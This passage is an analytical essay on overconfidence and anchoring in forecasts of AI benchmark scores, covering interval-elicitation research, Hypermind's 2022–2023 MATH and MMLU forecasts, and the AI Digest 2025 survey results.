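Soll and Klayman considered two causes. One is that people set their widths inconsistently. Suppose a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve and her 80% ranges have the right width on average, but half of them are 50% too narrow and the other half are 50% too wide. The narrow ranges contain the truth 48% of the time and the wide ones 95%, for an average of 71%, so she looks overconfident even though her average width is correct.

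The more important cause was that the ranges were systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an 80% range should extend 1.28 standard deviations either side of its centre. At 40% of that width, it extends only 0.51 standard deviations and contains the truth 39% of the time. A hit rate of 57% corresponds to ranges about 62% as wide as necessary.

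One explanation for the benefit of separate questions is that they lead people to think of more evidence. Someone asked for a low number looks for reasons the answer might be low, then looks for reasons it might be high when asked for the high number. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) attributes this idea to Soll and Klayman and compares it with the advice to consider the opposite of what one believes.

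People also become less overconfident when they judge a range instead of inventing one. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that overconfidence almost disappeared when participants estimated the probability that a given range contained the answer. They based a procedure on this finding, in which a researcher chooses a target probability, such as 90%, and shows the participant a range. The next range is narrower if the participant's estimate is above the target and wider if it is below, and this repeats until the estimate matches the target.

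A simpler version works with experts. *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a study in which experts gave a realistic lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, then stated their confidence that the range was right. Their 80% ranges contained the right answer 68.1% of the time. That is still too low but much better than 39%, though the two figures come from different people answering different questions.

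### Giving a probability to every possible range

A more thorough method is to divide the whole scale into ranges and have people give each range a probability, so that the probabilities add up to 100%. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) called this Subjective Probability Interval Estimates, or SPIES, in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, and compared it with ordinary 90% intervals in three experiments.

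To calculate a 90% interval from someone's SPIES answers, the researchers' program starts with the most probable range and adds neighbouring ranges until the next one would take the total above 90%. It then adds only as much of that range as it needs to reach 90%.

| Participants | Question | Hit rate, ordinary 90% interval | Hit rate, 90% interval from SPIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 Pittsburgh residents | Pittsburgh's high temperature a month ahead | 74% | 88% |
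| 116 online workers | Washington's high temperature a month ahead | 29% | 74% |
| 334 people in a laboratory | Years in which US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

In the first experiment, everyone answered in both formats and also gave the two ends of the range separately. Separate ends had the same hit rate as ordinary intervals, 74%, so the advantage that Soll and Klayman found is not dependable. SPIES intervals averaged 32°F wide, compared with 24°F for ordinary ones.

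In the second experiment, separate groups used each method. Only 24 people gave ordinary intervals, 7 of which contained the correct answer. The other 92 used SPIES with different scales and numbers of ranges. People who saw 20 ranges gave some probability to an average of 6.4, compared with 4.2 for people who saw ten. The extra ranges didn't make up for each one being smaller, so finer divisions produced narrower forecasts. This is an example of partition dependence, the tendency of probabilities to change with how the possible answers are divided into ranges.

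The presidents experiment is the most useful for benchmark forecasts because its scale had fixed ends. Every answer was between 1900 and 1999, just as every benchmark score is between 0% and 100%, and SPIES divided the century into ten decades. Participants gave ordinary intervals for eight presidents and used SPIES for the other eight. The ordinary intervals were 18 years wide on average, and the SPIES intervals were 36 years wide. The SPIES intervals still contained the correct answer only 77% of the time, when they should have contained it 90% of the time.

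Some of the effect lasted after people changed formats. Ordinary intervals averaged 16 years when people gave them first and 21 years when they had already used SPIES, which is still much closer to 16 than to 36. Haran and colleagues took the increase as a sign that SPIES had made participants consider more possibilities. In the earlier research by Winman and colleagues, the improvement vanished once people returned to ordinary intervals.

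SPIES did not bring the middle of people's intervals significantly closer to the truth in any of the three experiments, so a better format may not correct a central forecast that is much too low.

Researchers also dispute whether building a distribution always reduces overconfidence. Hu and Simmons (2023) had people predict outcomes such as the results of sports games and then state their confidence in those predictions. Giving probabilities to all the outcomes first usually made people more overconfident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed. Hu and Simmons measured confidence in one predicted outcome, while Haran and colleagues measured the width of a range, so both results could be correct.

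Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, separated people's ability to report uncertainty from their knowledge of the subject. Participants watched a series of numbers whose distribution the researchers had chosen. Some then rebuilt the distribution on a screen by stacking markers in columns, and others answered direct questions about its average or the range containing most of the numbers. Statistics calculated from the stacked markers were more accurate than the direct answers. Since everyone had the same information, this suggests that people can have a fairly good sense of a distribution and still describe it badly when asked for a range.

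### One belief about a benchmark in two formats

Suppose a forecaster expects the best score on some benchmark to be a little under 60% next year. An organiser using SPIES divides the scale into ten ranges, and she answers as follows:

| Score | Her probability |
|---|---|
| 30–40% | 5% |
| 40–50% | 20% |
| 50–60% | 30% |
| 60–70% | 30% |
| 70–80% | 15% |
| All others | 0% |

The three ranges from 40% to 70% contain 80% of her probability. To reach 90%, the program adds two thirds of the next range up, so her interval runs from 40% to about 77%. It is 37 points wide, almost the same as the average width from SPIES in the presidents experiment.

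If the organiser had asked her only for a 90% interval, it would probably have been about 18 points wide, judging by the average from the same experiment. Centred on her mean of 58%, it would run from 49% to 67%. The probabilities she gave in the table imply only a 53% chance that the score falls in that interval. A score of 72% would therefore count as a miss if she had given the interval directly, but as a hit if she had filled in the table.

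A bell curve with an 18-point 90% interval has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, while her SPIES answers have one of about 11. If the tool limits the standard deviation to 6 points, she will never reach the limit when she gives a simple range, but she would find it far too low after filling in the SPIES table. Forecasters who never complain about a limit might therefore have complained if they had used a different format.

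### Judging a narrow forecast

People give narrow ranges even without a limit, so an analyst can't conclude from a narrow forecast that the tool made it narrow. Two of the four 90% intervals from Hypermind's crowd for 2022 contained the result, a hit rate that McKenzie and colleagues consider typical of people who can choose any width. The comparison is rough, because Hypermind combined many people's curves and paid for accuracy, but it means the misses alone are not evidence against the tool.

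A limit can still do harm even when people would be overconfident without one. Haran and colleagues describe a calculator on the website of Freddie Mac, the American mortgage company, that asked users how fast home prices would rise. It rejected negative numbers, so anyone who expected a fall couldn't enter it. Average US house prices then fell by as much as 12% a year.

An analyst also can't correct narrow forecasts by multiplying every width by the same number, because Soll and Klayman found that overconfidence varied greatly with the format and the subject, and also between men and women. A reader commenting on *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, concluded from the research that no mathematical correction would work consistently, although some psychological methods might help a lot.

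The laboratory figures may not apply directly to AI benchmarks either. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about one of many similar events, such as a coin flip, from uncertainty about a single knowable fact, such as the year a president was elected. Next month's temperature in Pittsburgh is close to the first kind, and decades of weather records show how much it varies. A new benchmark has no long record of scores, and nobody can look up next year's best score yet. Forecasters could therefore be more overconfident about it than the laboratory figures suggest, or less if they recognise the difficulty.

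At least one group of AI forecasters seems to have given wide enough ranges. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a 2016 survey in which 352 experts predicted when AI would reach various milestones. Only one of their 90% intervals had turned out to be wrong, the one for AI beating humans at the video game Angry Birds. If these intervals came from the panel's combined forecast, disagreement among the experts would have made them wider than a typical expert's own. The experts were also predicting dates, and an interval that extends decades into the future is unlikely to be proved wrong within the first few years.

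## Hypermind, 2022–2023: showing forecasters the current score

Hypermind's second-year forecast for MMLU was centred far too low, which a limit on the forecast's width does little to explain. In July 2022, the crowd's median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, but the record by then was 86.4%. One participant later suggested that some forecasters had made lower forecasts because the website showed them the current score.

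### A participant's guess

Ted Sanders, a participant, left a comment under Steinhardt's 2023 review of the forecasts. He describes himself on the Effective Altruism Forum as a member of the technical staff at OpenAI. Sanders recalled that Hypermind had plotted the current values. He called this "a generally nice feature", but guessed that it had the side effect of anchoring ignorant forecasters downward, meaning that seeing the current values pulled their estimates lower.

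Sanders, who also remembered the cap on width, skipped the MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's result. He was guessing about other people, since he entered no MMLU forecast that the display could have influenced. Other people's forecasts are also likely to look ignorant to someone who already knows the answer.

He thought Hypermind's traders were less informed than other forecasters, and he asked whether the 2023 results included forecasts from the previous year that nobody had updated. He did not consider the display the main explanation.

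### The forecasts for June 2023

In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt (2022) compared his own predictions with those of the two crowds. The trend figures in the table extend his estimates of past progress by twelve months.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Current score, July 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind median | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus median | 74% | 82–83% |
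| Score if the earlier trend continued | 85.1% | 81.9% |
| Actual score, June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Hypermind's median was 5.5 points too low on MATH and 13.9 points too low on MMLU. The smaller error on MATH seems to count against Sanders's guess.

However, the crowd was about equally cautious on both benchmarks, with medians roughly 10 points below those on Metaculus. This caution helped on MATH, because Metaculus users expected too much. According to Metaculus, their median later rose to 76.3%. That was 6.7 points too high, slightly further from the actual score than Hypermind's July figure.

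The forecasts were also cautious relative to past progress. Steinhardt estimated that the record score had been rising by about 2.9 points a month on MATH and 1.2 on MMLU, or 34.8 and 14.4 points a year. Hypermind's crowd expected gains of 13.8 and 5 points, or 40% and 35% of those yearly rates. Progress then slowed to 55% of its earlier rate on MATH and sped up to 131% on MMLU, so similar caution produced a fairly good forecast for MATH and a bad one for MMLU.

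The near match between 40% and 35% is partly luck. Steinhardt's rate for MMLU was a judgement call, because the results he listed give anywhere from 0.8 to 2.5 points a month, depending on which are compared. If the trend was 0.8 points a month, the crowd expected progress at about half that rate. The MATH trend rests on two scores, and nearly all of the rise came on a single day.

The MATH and MMLU forecasts could even have been equally wide. If each forecast were a normal curve centred on its median, any standard deviation between 3.4 and 8.4 points would have put the MATH result inside a 90% interval and the MMLU result outside. Hypermind may still have been limiting the width of forecasts in 2022, because Sanders wrote in 2023 that "last year's version" had this limit. If so, the limit could have made the MMLU miss look worse.

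These medians are from July. In the closing forecasts, the MATH result was still inside the crowd's range and the MMLU result was still far outside it.

The good result on MATH is therefore not evidence against Sanders's guess. A display that pulled everyone towards the current score could have produced both results, but so could anything else that made the crowd cautious about AI in general.

### Anchoring on a number

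The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by Tversky and Kahneman. Participants watched the researchers spin a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65. The participants then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect, so Hypermind's prize money might not have prevented anchoring among its forecasters either.

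The two numbers on the wheel were 55 points apart and the median estimates were 20 points apart. Each extra point on the wheel therefore moved the estimate by about 0.36 points. Suppose a current score pulls forecasters with the same strength. Someone who would otherwise have predicted 82% on MMLU, like Steinhardt, would answer

82 − 0.36 × (82 − 67.5) ≈ 77%

With anchoring of this strength, someone who would otherwise have predicted 73% on MATH would answer about 65%. Hypermind's median forecasts were 64.1% on MATH and 72.5% on MMLU. Anchoring could therefore account for almost all of the difference from Steinhardt's forecast on MATH, and roughly half of the difference on MMLU.

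This calculation shows only that the effect could be large enough to matter. Steinhardt had looked up the current scores too, so his medians don't show what people would predict without seeing those scores. The estimate of the pull's strength comes from a trivia question that most participants knew little about, and the pull could easily be different for a benchmark.

The wheel's number also had nothing to do with the United Nations, so any influence it had was a mistake. A benchmark's current score, however, is evidence about next year's score, and forecasters should give it a lot of weight. If a forecast is near the current score, an analyst can't tell from that alone whether the forecaster gave the score too much weight.

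### Damping a trend

If Hypermind's plot included earlier scores, forecasters may have seen a rising line. Lawrence and Makridakis found in *Factors Affecting Judgmental Forecasts and Confidence Intervals* (1989) that people who extend a line by eye tend to flatten it, which psychologists call trend damping. Such forecasts are too low when the series is rising and too high when it is falling.

One possible cause is that people anchor on the last point of the chart and adjust too little, which would always leave their forecasts below a rising trend. Harvey and Reimers (2013) tested this explanation in *Trend Damping* and found that it did not account for series that rose only gently or whose growth was already slowing. Participants drew the continuation of those series too steep. Harvey and Reimers found that experience explained the errors better. People expect a new series to behave like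 the ones they usually see, so they flatten unusually steep trends and steepen unusually shallow ones.

Flattening the trend is often right for benchmarks. Scores can't pass 100%, and Steinhardt noted that large early gains on a new benchmark tend to give way to slower ones. On one benchmark he looked at, the record rose from 67% to 86% within a month or two, then took four months to pass 90%. He therefore deliberately damped the trends in his own forecasts. For MATH, he guessed that progress would be 60% as fast as before, which gave a forecast of 71%. The actual score was 69.6%.

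He chose 75% on MMLU because he assumed that people had already made enough attempts at the benchmark to exhaust the large early gains. Progress didn't slow. Hypermind's forecasters assumed an even greater slowdown, whether because of a chart or a general belief that AI progress would soon lose momentum.

### Underestimating exponential growth

People do even worse with quantities that multiply. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria gave participants a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to predict its value five years after the last one. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is around 22,000. About two thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of that.

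This bias is a poor fit for benchmark scores, which cannot exceed 100%. The MATH record had multiplied by seven in 16 months, and another such increase would have taken it to about 370%. Hypermind's forecasters also didn't simply extrapolate linearly. Their original forecasts for MATH, from 12.7% in 2022 to 52% in 2025, rose by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7 each year, which is close to exponential growth. Their forecast for 2022 was still far too low.

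The bias could matter more for forecasts of what drives the scores, such as training computation. A reader commenting on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* compared the share of MMLU questions that models got wrong with the amount of computation used to train them. The share fell from 72.1% for RoBERTa, an early language model, to 30% for GPT-3.5 and 13.6% for GPT-4, while training computation grew about 13,000-fold. On those figures, each tenfold increase in computation removes about a third of the remaining errors. The GPT-4 estimate rests partly on a leak, so the numbers are rough. But if the relationship roughly holds, a forecaster who underestimates how fast computation will grow will also underestimate scores, and a chart of scores alone would not correct the mistake about computation.

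### Metaculus users saw the same scores

All three biases would affect people on any website that gave them the same information, and Metaculus also showed its users the current scores. Its MATH question included the 2022 result of 50.3%, and its MMLU question included the 67.5%. Metaculus medians were still about 10 points higher than Hypermind's, so simply seeing the current score can't explain the gap.

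The way the score is shown might affect forecasts. On Metaculus, it appeared in a sentence saying that the result had fallen well outside the earlier forecasters' intervals, which is practically a warning to aim higher. A point on a graph comes with no such warning, and forecasters may find it harder to ignore while they draw a curve. Sanders didn't say whether the plot was next to the input tool or somewhere else on the page.

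Forecasters can also use numbers other than the current score, such as other forecasts. After an hour's work with his research group, Steinhardt had a median of 71% for MATH. He then saw that the Metaculus median was 74% and raised his own to 73%, because he thought the crowd's forecast was informative. That is generally a reasonable thing to do, but the actual score was 69.6%, so the change made his forecast slightly worse. The adjustment also means that his agreement with Metaculus on MATH isn't fully independent evidence that Hypermind's crowd was too cautious. On MMLU, his own forecast of 82% was already close to the Metaculus forecast, so he didn't change it.

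### Outdated forecasts and less informed forecasters

Sanders asked whether some entrants had left old forecasts in place. In 2021, the crowd predicted a score of 21% on MATH for June 2023, less than half of what Minerva scored a year before that date. A few forecasts like that would have pulled the combined forecast down.

A few old forecasts would not have been enough to explain the whole gap, however. Suppose Hypermind pooled everyone's curves, and entrants who updated their forecasts agreed with Steinhardt. He put about 29% of his probability on MATH scores below 64.1%, so old forecasts would have needed about 30% of the total weight to bring the combined median down to that score. This would have given the combined curve a large second hump far below the existing record. Such a curve is hard to reconcile with Steinhardt's description of Hypermind's MATH forecast as narrower than his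 own.

Old forecasts would have stood out less on MMLU, because the crowd had predicted 57.1% for 2022 and its old predictions for 2023 may have been close to the new record of 67.5%. By the same calculation, they would have needed about 40% of the weight to explain the miss. Hypermind's records would show how many forecasts dated from 2021. Without those records, it seems plausible that outdated forecasts contributed to the miss on MMLU, but they probably don't explain the low median on MATH.

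Lack of knowledge explains more. The MMLU record in July 2022 belonged to Chinchilla, a model from DeepMind. Chinchilla scored 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57. Minerva scored 75% on the same subjects when it answered each question many times and took the most common answer. Anyone who combined the strengths of the two models would gain

(75 − 54.9) × 19/57 ≈ 6.7 points

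and reach about 74.2%. So existing methods were already good enough to beat the crowd's median for the following June. Someone still had to train a model that combined them, since the two belonged to different organisations, and Steinhardt thought there was a 65% chance of that.

Steinhardt also counted six language models since the start of 2019 that had broadly set new records, or about 1.7 a year. If such releases arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or about 18%. Without a new release, he expected the MMLU record to stay between 67.5% and 74.2%. The Hypermind crowd's median was inside this range, so the crowd gave at least a 50% chance to scores that he expected mainly if no important new model came out.

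Four weeks before the contest closed, Steinhardt published this reasoning, which entrants could have read for free, and wrote that Hypermind's median seemed too low. In October, a Google model called Flan-PaLM scored 75.2%, raising the record above the crowd's July median more than eight months before the deadline. The forecast would have been too low even without GPT-4, which made the error much larger.

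For MATH, Steinhardt's group listed ways to improve on Minerva and estimated the gain from each. A better method of choosing among many attempted answers might add 8 points and perhaps as many as 25. Training on more mathematical text might add 5, and better prompts to reason step by step might add 3 to 5. Training the underlying model on more data for its size could add 4. Steinhardt found a total gain of 14 points easy to imagine, 21 fairly plausible and 28 not out of the question. A gain of 14 points would have taken the record to about 64%, almost exactly Hypermind's median. An entrant who knew of only one or two of these methods could have arrived at the crowd's forecast without using a graph.

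The effects of ignorance and anchoring are hard to separate here, because Sanders expected the displayed score to affect uninformed forecasters in particular. Someone who hasn't read the Minerva paper may have only the score on the screen to work with, rather than the many numbers available to someone who has. The same display might have done no harm if Hypermind had attracted better-informed people.

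### The case for showing the current score

Hiding the current score could easily have made the forecasts less accurate. A forecaster who doesn't see it has to remember it or look it up, and may start from an old one. This seems to have happened to superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament who were unaware of Minerva's result on MATH. Forecasters who know the current score also won't assign probability to scores below it.

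Over short periods, the current record is a surprisingly difficult forecast to improve on. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied world records in speedrunning, where players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. They found that improvements followed a power law, and a statistical model based on this pattern did better than predicting that a record would not change over some period, such as the next month (*p* < 10⁻⁵, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce such an advantage). The model also did better than the best moving average, chosen with hindsight from a set, but the evidence for this was weak (*p* = 0.15).

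Erdil and Sevilla then applied the approach to machine-learning benchmarks and again beat the no-change forecast. A month-ahead forecast will usually do well if it stays close to the current score and allows for a small chance of a jump.

Hypermind's forecasters had to predict scores almost a year ahead. Predicting no change from the displayed score would have been 19.3 points too low on MATH and 18.9 on MMLU. The crowd did better, with errors of 5.5 and 13.9 points, though its MMLU forecast was still far too low. Forecasts a year ahead don't always end up too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers the 2025 AI Digest survey, whose median benchmark forecasts were nearly accurate.

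If anchoring did lower Hypermind's forecasts, the organisers would have done better to add information than to remove the score. On MMLU, they could have added that Minerva's results implied about 74% was already within reach. If anchoring were as strong as in the wheel experiment, a forecaster anchored on 74.2% would be closer to the outcome than one anchored on 67.5%. But organisers who choose such facts are partly making the forecast themselves, and they may choose badly.

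### One number or a line

Sanders's phrase "plotted the current values" could mean a single point for each benchmark or a graph of past records, and the two could affect forecasts quite differently. A forecaster who sees only that the MMLU record is 67.5% can't tell whether it usually rises by 2 points a year or by 15, and may well predict a score only a little higher, such as 72.5%.

A graph of past MMLU scores would probably have helped forecasters. It would have shown GPT-3 at 43.9% in July 2020, Gopher at 60% in December 2021 and Chinchilla at 67.5% in March 2022. Extending that line at Steinhardt's rate would have given a forecast of 81.9%, and even half that rate would have given about 75%.

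On MATH, a graph could have made forecasts worse. It would have had only two points, 6.9% and 50.3%, and a straight line through them leads to 85.1%. That is 15.5 points above the actual score, a larger error than the crowd made on MMLU. Damping would have protected forecasters from this misleading trend. A graph can therefore pull forecasts up or down depending on the benchmark's history, while a single current score can only pull them down, because it is never above the eventual record.

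A randomised experiment could separate these effects by showing some forecasters no score, some the current score alone, and some a graph of past records. If the current score anchors people, those who see it alone should give lower forecasts than those who see no score, at least among people who already knew roughly what the record was. Organisers would need to ask forecasters beforehand what they think the record is, because someone who thought the MATH record was 7% and learns that it is 50.3% will sensibly raise their forecast. Such increases could hide anchoring among the people who already knew.

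An organiser could also vary which true score is shown prominently. Half the forecasters could be shown the best result by any model and half the best result by a freely downloadable one, with both figures in the background text for everyone. Since both groups would have the same facts, a difference between their forecasts would be good evidence that the prominent number itself influenced them.

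## The AI Digest survey: benchmark forecasts for the end of 2025

At the end of 2024, several hundred people forecast how well AI would score on five benchmarks a year later, using a form that showed the current scores. If seeing the current score makes people forecast too low, as Sanders guessed it had on Hypermind, the median forecasts in this survey should also have been too low. Two were too low, two were almost exactly right, and one was too high.

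### What respondents saw and entered

AI Digest, a website that publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, created the survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. One of the researchers, Eli Lifland, had complained in 2021 about Hypermind's width limits. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people responded to the survey (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). All questions were optional, and each benchmark question received between 345 and 380 answers.

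In AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, respondents gave a median forecast for the best score on each benchmark by 31 December 2025. They could also give an 80% interval, normally from the 10% to the 90% quantile, and explain their reasoning. Fewer than four in ten gave a valid interval. Answers were private by default, and good forecasters might be listed on a leaderboard.

The organisers gave respondents a background note for each question, with the best AI results so far, sometimes an older score for comparison, and a human score where they had one. The note for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, listed the current record of 24.5%, an earlier score of 12.24% from April 2024, and a score of 72.4% for computer science students. Some notes also had charts, such as one showing how long the fastest human team had taken on each hacking problem in Cybench.

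The organisers also decided which results would count. An AI system's computing could not cost more than paying a human to do the same work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, only a system's first attempt counted. The rules copied into Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* allowed up to ten attempts on Cybench, because human teams in hacking competitions can usually submit more than one answer.

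### Forecasts and results

During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, whose reported results raised some of the starting scores. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's review with a calculation of the gain predicted by the median forecast as a percentage of the actual gain. Anything above 100% is an overestimate.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of gain anticipated |
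|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning engineering | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 127% (177%) |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 98% (96%) |

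RE-Bench comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. A system scores 0 if it doesn't improve on the starting code and 1 if it matches a strong reference solution. It can score above 1 by beating that solution.

Some of the outcomes are uncertain. The RE-Bench result is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thought untested models might have done better. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final test differed slightly from the one respondents had read about. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld outcome as 66.3%, which would make the median predicted gain 85% of the actual gain.

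On SWE-bench Verified, respondents who gave high forecasts argued that programming suits models trained to reason step by step and that AI companies tune their models specifically for this benchmark. Some added that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI agreed with these arguments and was puzzled that scores hadn't risen further. But 88% was a demanding forecast, because a single model would have had to solve more problems than the 87% solved by all the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark put together.

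*AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland co-wrote, contained a similar mistake. It predicted that the score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the best score at that point was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. This is weak evidence of a general tendency, because the survey reached many of its respondents through the same circle of people.

### FrontierMath before and after o3

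The FrontierMath median looks nearly perfect, but it combines two groups that were both well off. Before o3, the record was 2%, and respondents' median was around 30 points below the eventual result, or roughly 11%. After OpenAI reported about 24% for o3, the median was around 10 points above the result, or roughly 51%. (Epoch AI writes "30%" and "10%", but a relative error of 30% would put the earlier median at about 28%, and Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's 24% had already exceeded it.)

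The earlier group therefore predicted about a quarter of the actual gain from 2%, and the later group predicted about 1.6 times the actual gain from 24%. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 138 answered before o3 was announced and 275 after, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. If the survey had closed a day before the announcement, its FrontierMath forecast would now look as bad as Hypermind's first forecast for MATH.

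The 24% score shown on the survey form may have caused part of the later group's overestimate. That score came from OpenAI's own testing, but Epoch AI's tests determined the outcome, and o3 scored at most about 18.7% on those. A forecaster who predicted the right gain but added it to 24% would have been about 5 points too high, which is half of the later group's error.

### The miss on Cybench

The survey form listed the Cybench record as 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. The organisers didn't know this while the survey was open. If respondents had started from 45% and expected the same gain of 27 points, their median would have been 72%, halving the 20-point error. If they had expected the record to grow by the same factor, their median would have been about 80%, very close to the actual result. Nobody can tell which kind of reasoning was more common.

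A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, and from the explanations Epoch AI guessed at two other causes. Some respondents didn't extend the existing trend and said only that they expected the benchmark to be hard. They had reason to expect this, because the background note described one problem that had taken the first professional team almost 25 hours.

Many forecasters also expected AI companies to withhold high scores, because these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks and might bring unwelcome scrutiny. This was a reasonable guess about any single company. In May 2025, for example, o3 still had no public Cybench score, although OpenAI had published the model's results on an internal set of hacking problems. But the question was about the best reported score, so only one company had to publish. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32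 of the 39 problems the company set up from the original 40.

The wording therefore made respondents forecast both what AI would be able to do and what companies would disclose. Someone who thought AI would solve 80% of the problems could sensibly have answered 62%. An organiser interested only in ability could ask what the best model would score if an independent tester had access to it.

### How respondents used the starting scores

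Respondents clearly used the numbers on the form. Some who expected slower progress on SWE-bench Verified reasoned from 55%, even though o3 had reportedly reached 71.7%. Epoch AI thinks this probably happened because the organisers updated the reference numbers only several weeks after the survey opened. The organisers did not accept the 71.7% because they understood it to be the best of five attempts, but another system had reached 62% in December.

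Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, describes doing the same when she forecast the combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. She predicted about $17 billion, and the result was about $30 billion. At first she blamed her misreading of "annualised", but then realised she must have multiplied the starting figure on the form by the growth she expected.

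That starting figure, $4.7 billion, was OpenAI's revenue from August and was out of date by the end of 2024, when the real figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the number on the form, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion. The old figure could therefore explain about 40% of the error. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year, faster than almost anyone expected.

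People multiplied the figure on the form by the growth they expected, so any error in the figure carried through to their forecasts. On both Cybench and revenue, the form's figure was too low, and so was the median forecast. This differs from the anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment, where the number was irrelevant to the question.

The SWE-bench forecast makes anchoring as strong as in that experiment unlikely, at least on this benchmark. If the 55% on the form had pulled estimates 0.36 of the way towards itself, as the wheel's number did, people who answered 88% would otherwise have answered

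(88 − 0.36 × 55) / 0.64 ≈ 107%

which is impossible. For those who had 71.7% in mind, the same calculation gives 97%, an almost perfect score. A weaker pull could still have lowered the medians a little without making them too low.

A low starting number also did not keep forecasts low on a question about public opinion. The note showed that under 0.5% of Americans had recently named advances in computers and technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, more than four times as high, and the actual figure was about 0.6%.

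The human scores in the notes may have raised forecasts. The median forecast was 74% of the way from the AI record to the students' score on OSWorld, and 74% of the way from the AI record to the best human result listed, 1.27, on RE-Bench. Respondents may have reasoned that AI would get most of the way to human level within a year, although the matching percentages could easily be a coincidence. On Cybench, where human teams had solved every problem, the median forecast was only 42% of the way from the AI record to the human score.

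None of this tests Sanders's guess directly, because there was no comparison group without access to the scores. He was also worried about uninformed forecasters, whereas these respondents followed AI closely.

### Who answered, and how wide their ranges were

AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through X and its monthly newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of them had five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. These respondents would probably have made higher forecasts than Hypermind's whatever form they were given.

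People who expected such machines by 2030 generally gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but were no more accurate. Their average score was −0.014, against 0.059 for the later group, on a leaderboard where scores ranged from about −6 to 2. A difference this small could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39).

Timing seems to have mattered more. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project came 16th overall and 14th among those who answered after o3, so only two of the top 16 had answered earlier. One was Cotra, who made her forecasts on 13 December. If timing made no difference, two or fewer early respondents would reach the top 16 about 6% of the time. This is suggestive, and it fits the FrontierMath results, where respondents who answered a week later had a much better starting score.

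The 80% intervals were surprisingly well calibrated across the five benchmarks. About 81% of the 684 valid intervals contained the result, ranging from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. This is much closer to 80% than the 39% to 57% in Soll and Klayman's laboratory studies. But only a minority of forecasters chose to do the extra work of giving intervals, and five outcomes are too few to establish that these forecasters are well calibrated in general. On the revenue question, only 58% of intervals contained the result.

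The organisers also invited people to answer the same questions on public forecasting sites, which could have allowed a comparison of input tools with the wording held fixed. But Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* at one point had only three to five forecasters per question, too few to learn anything about the input tool's effect. Their estimates were 62.3% for Cybench and 14% for FrontierMath.

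### The 2026 edition

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again, and the new round closed on 25 January 2026. Its benchmark questions are about where the benchmarks will stand on 31 December 2026, so the final results are not yet known.

One question is about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on dozens of benchmarks into one number. The highest value was 154 when Cotra predicted 169 for the end of 2026. She expected the index to keep rising at about its recent pace of 15.5 points a year. On Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, traders at one point gave about a 73% chance to a score of 170 or more, which implies a higher median than hers.

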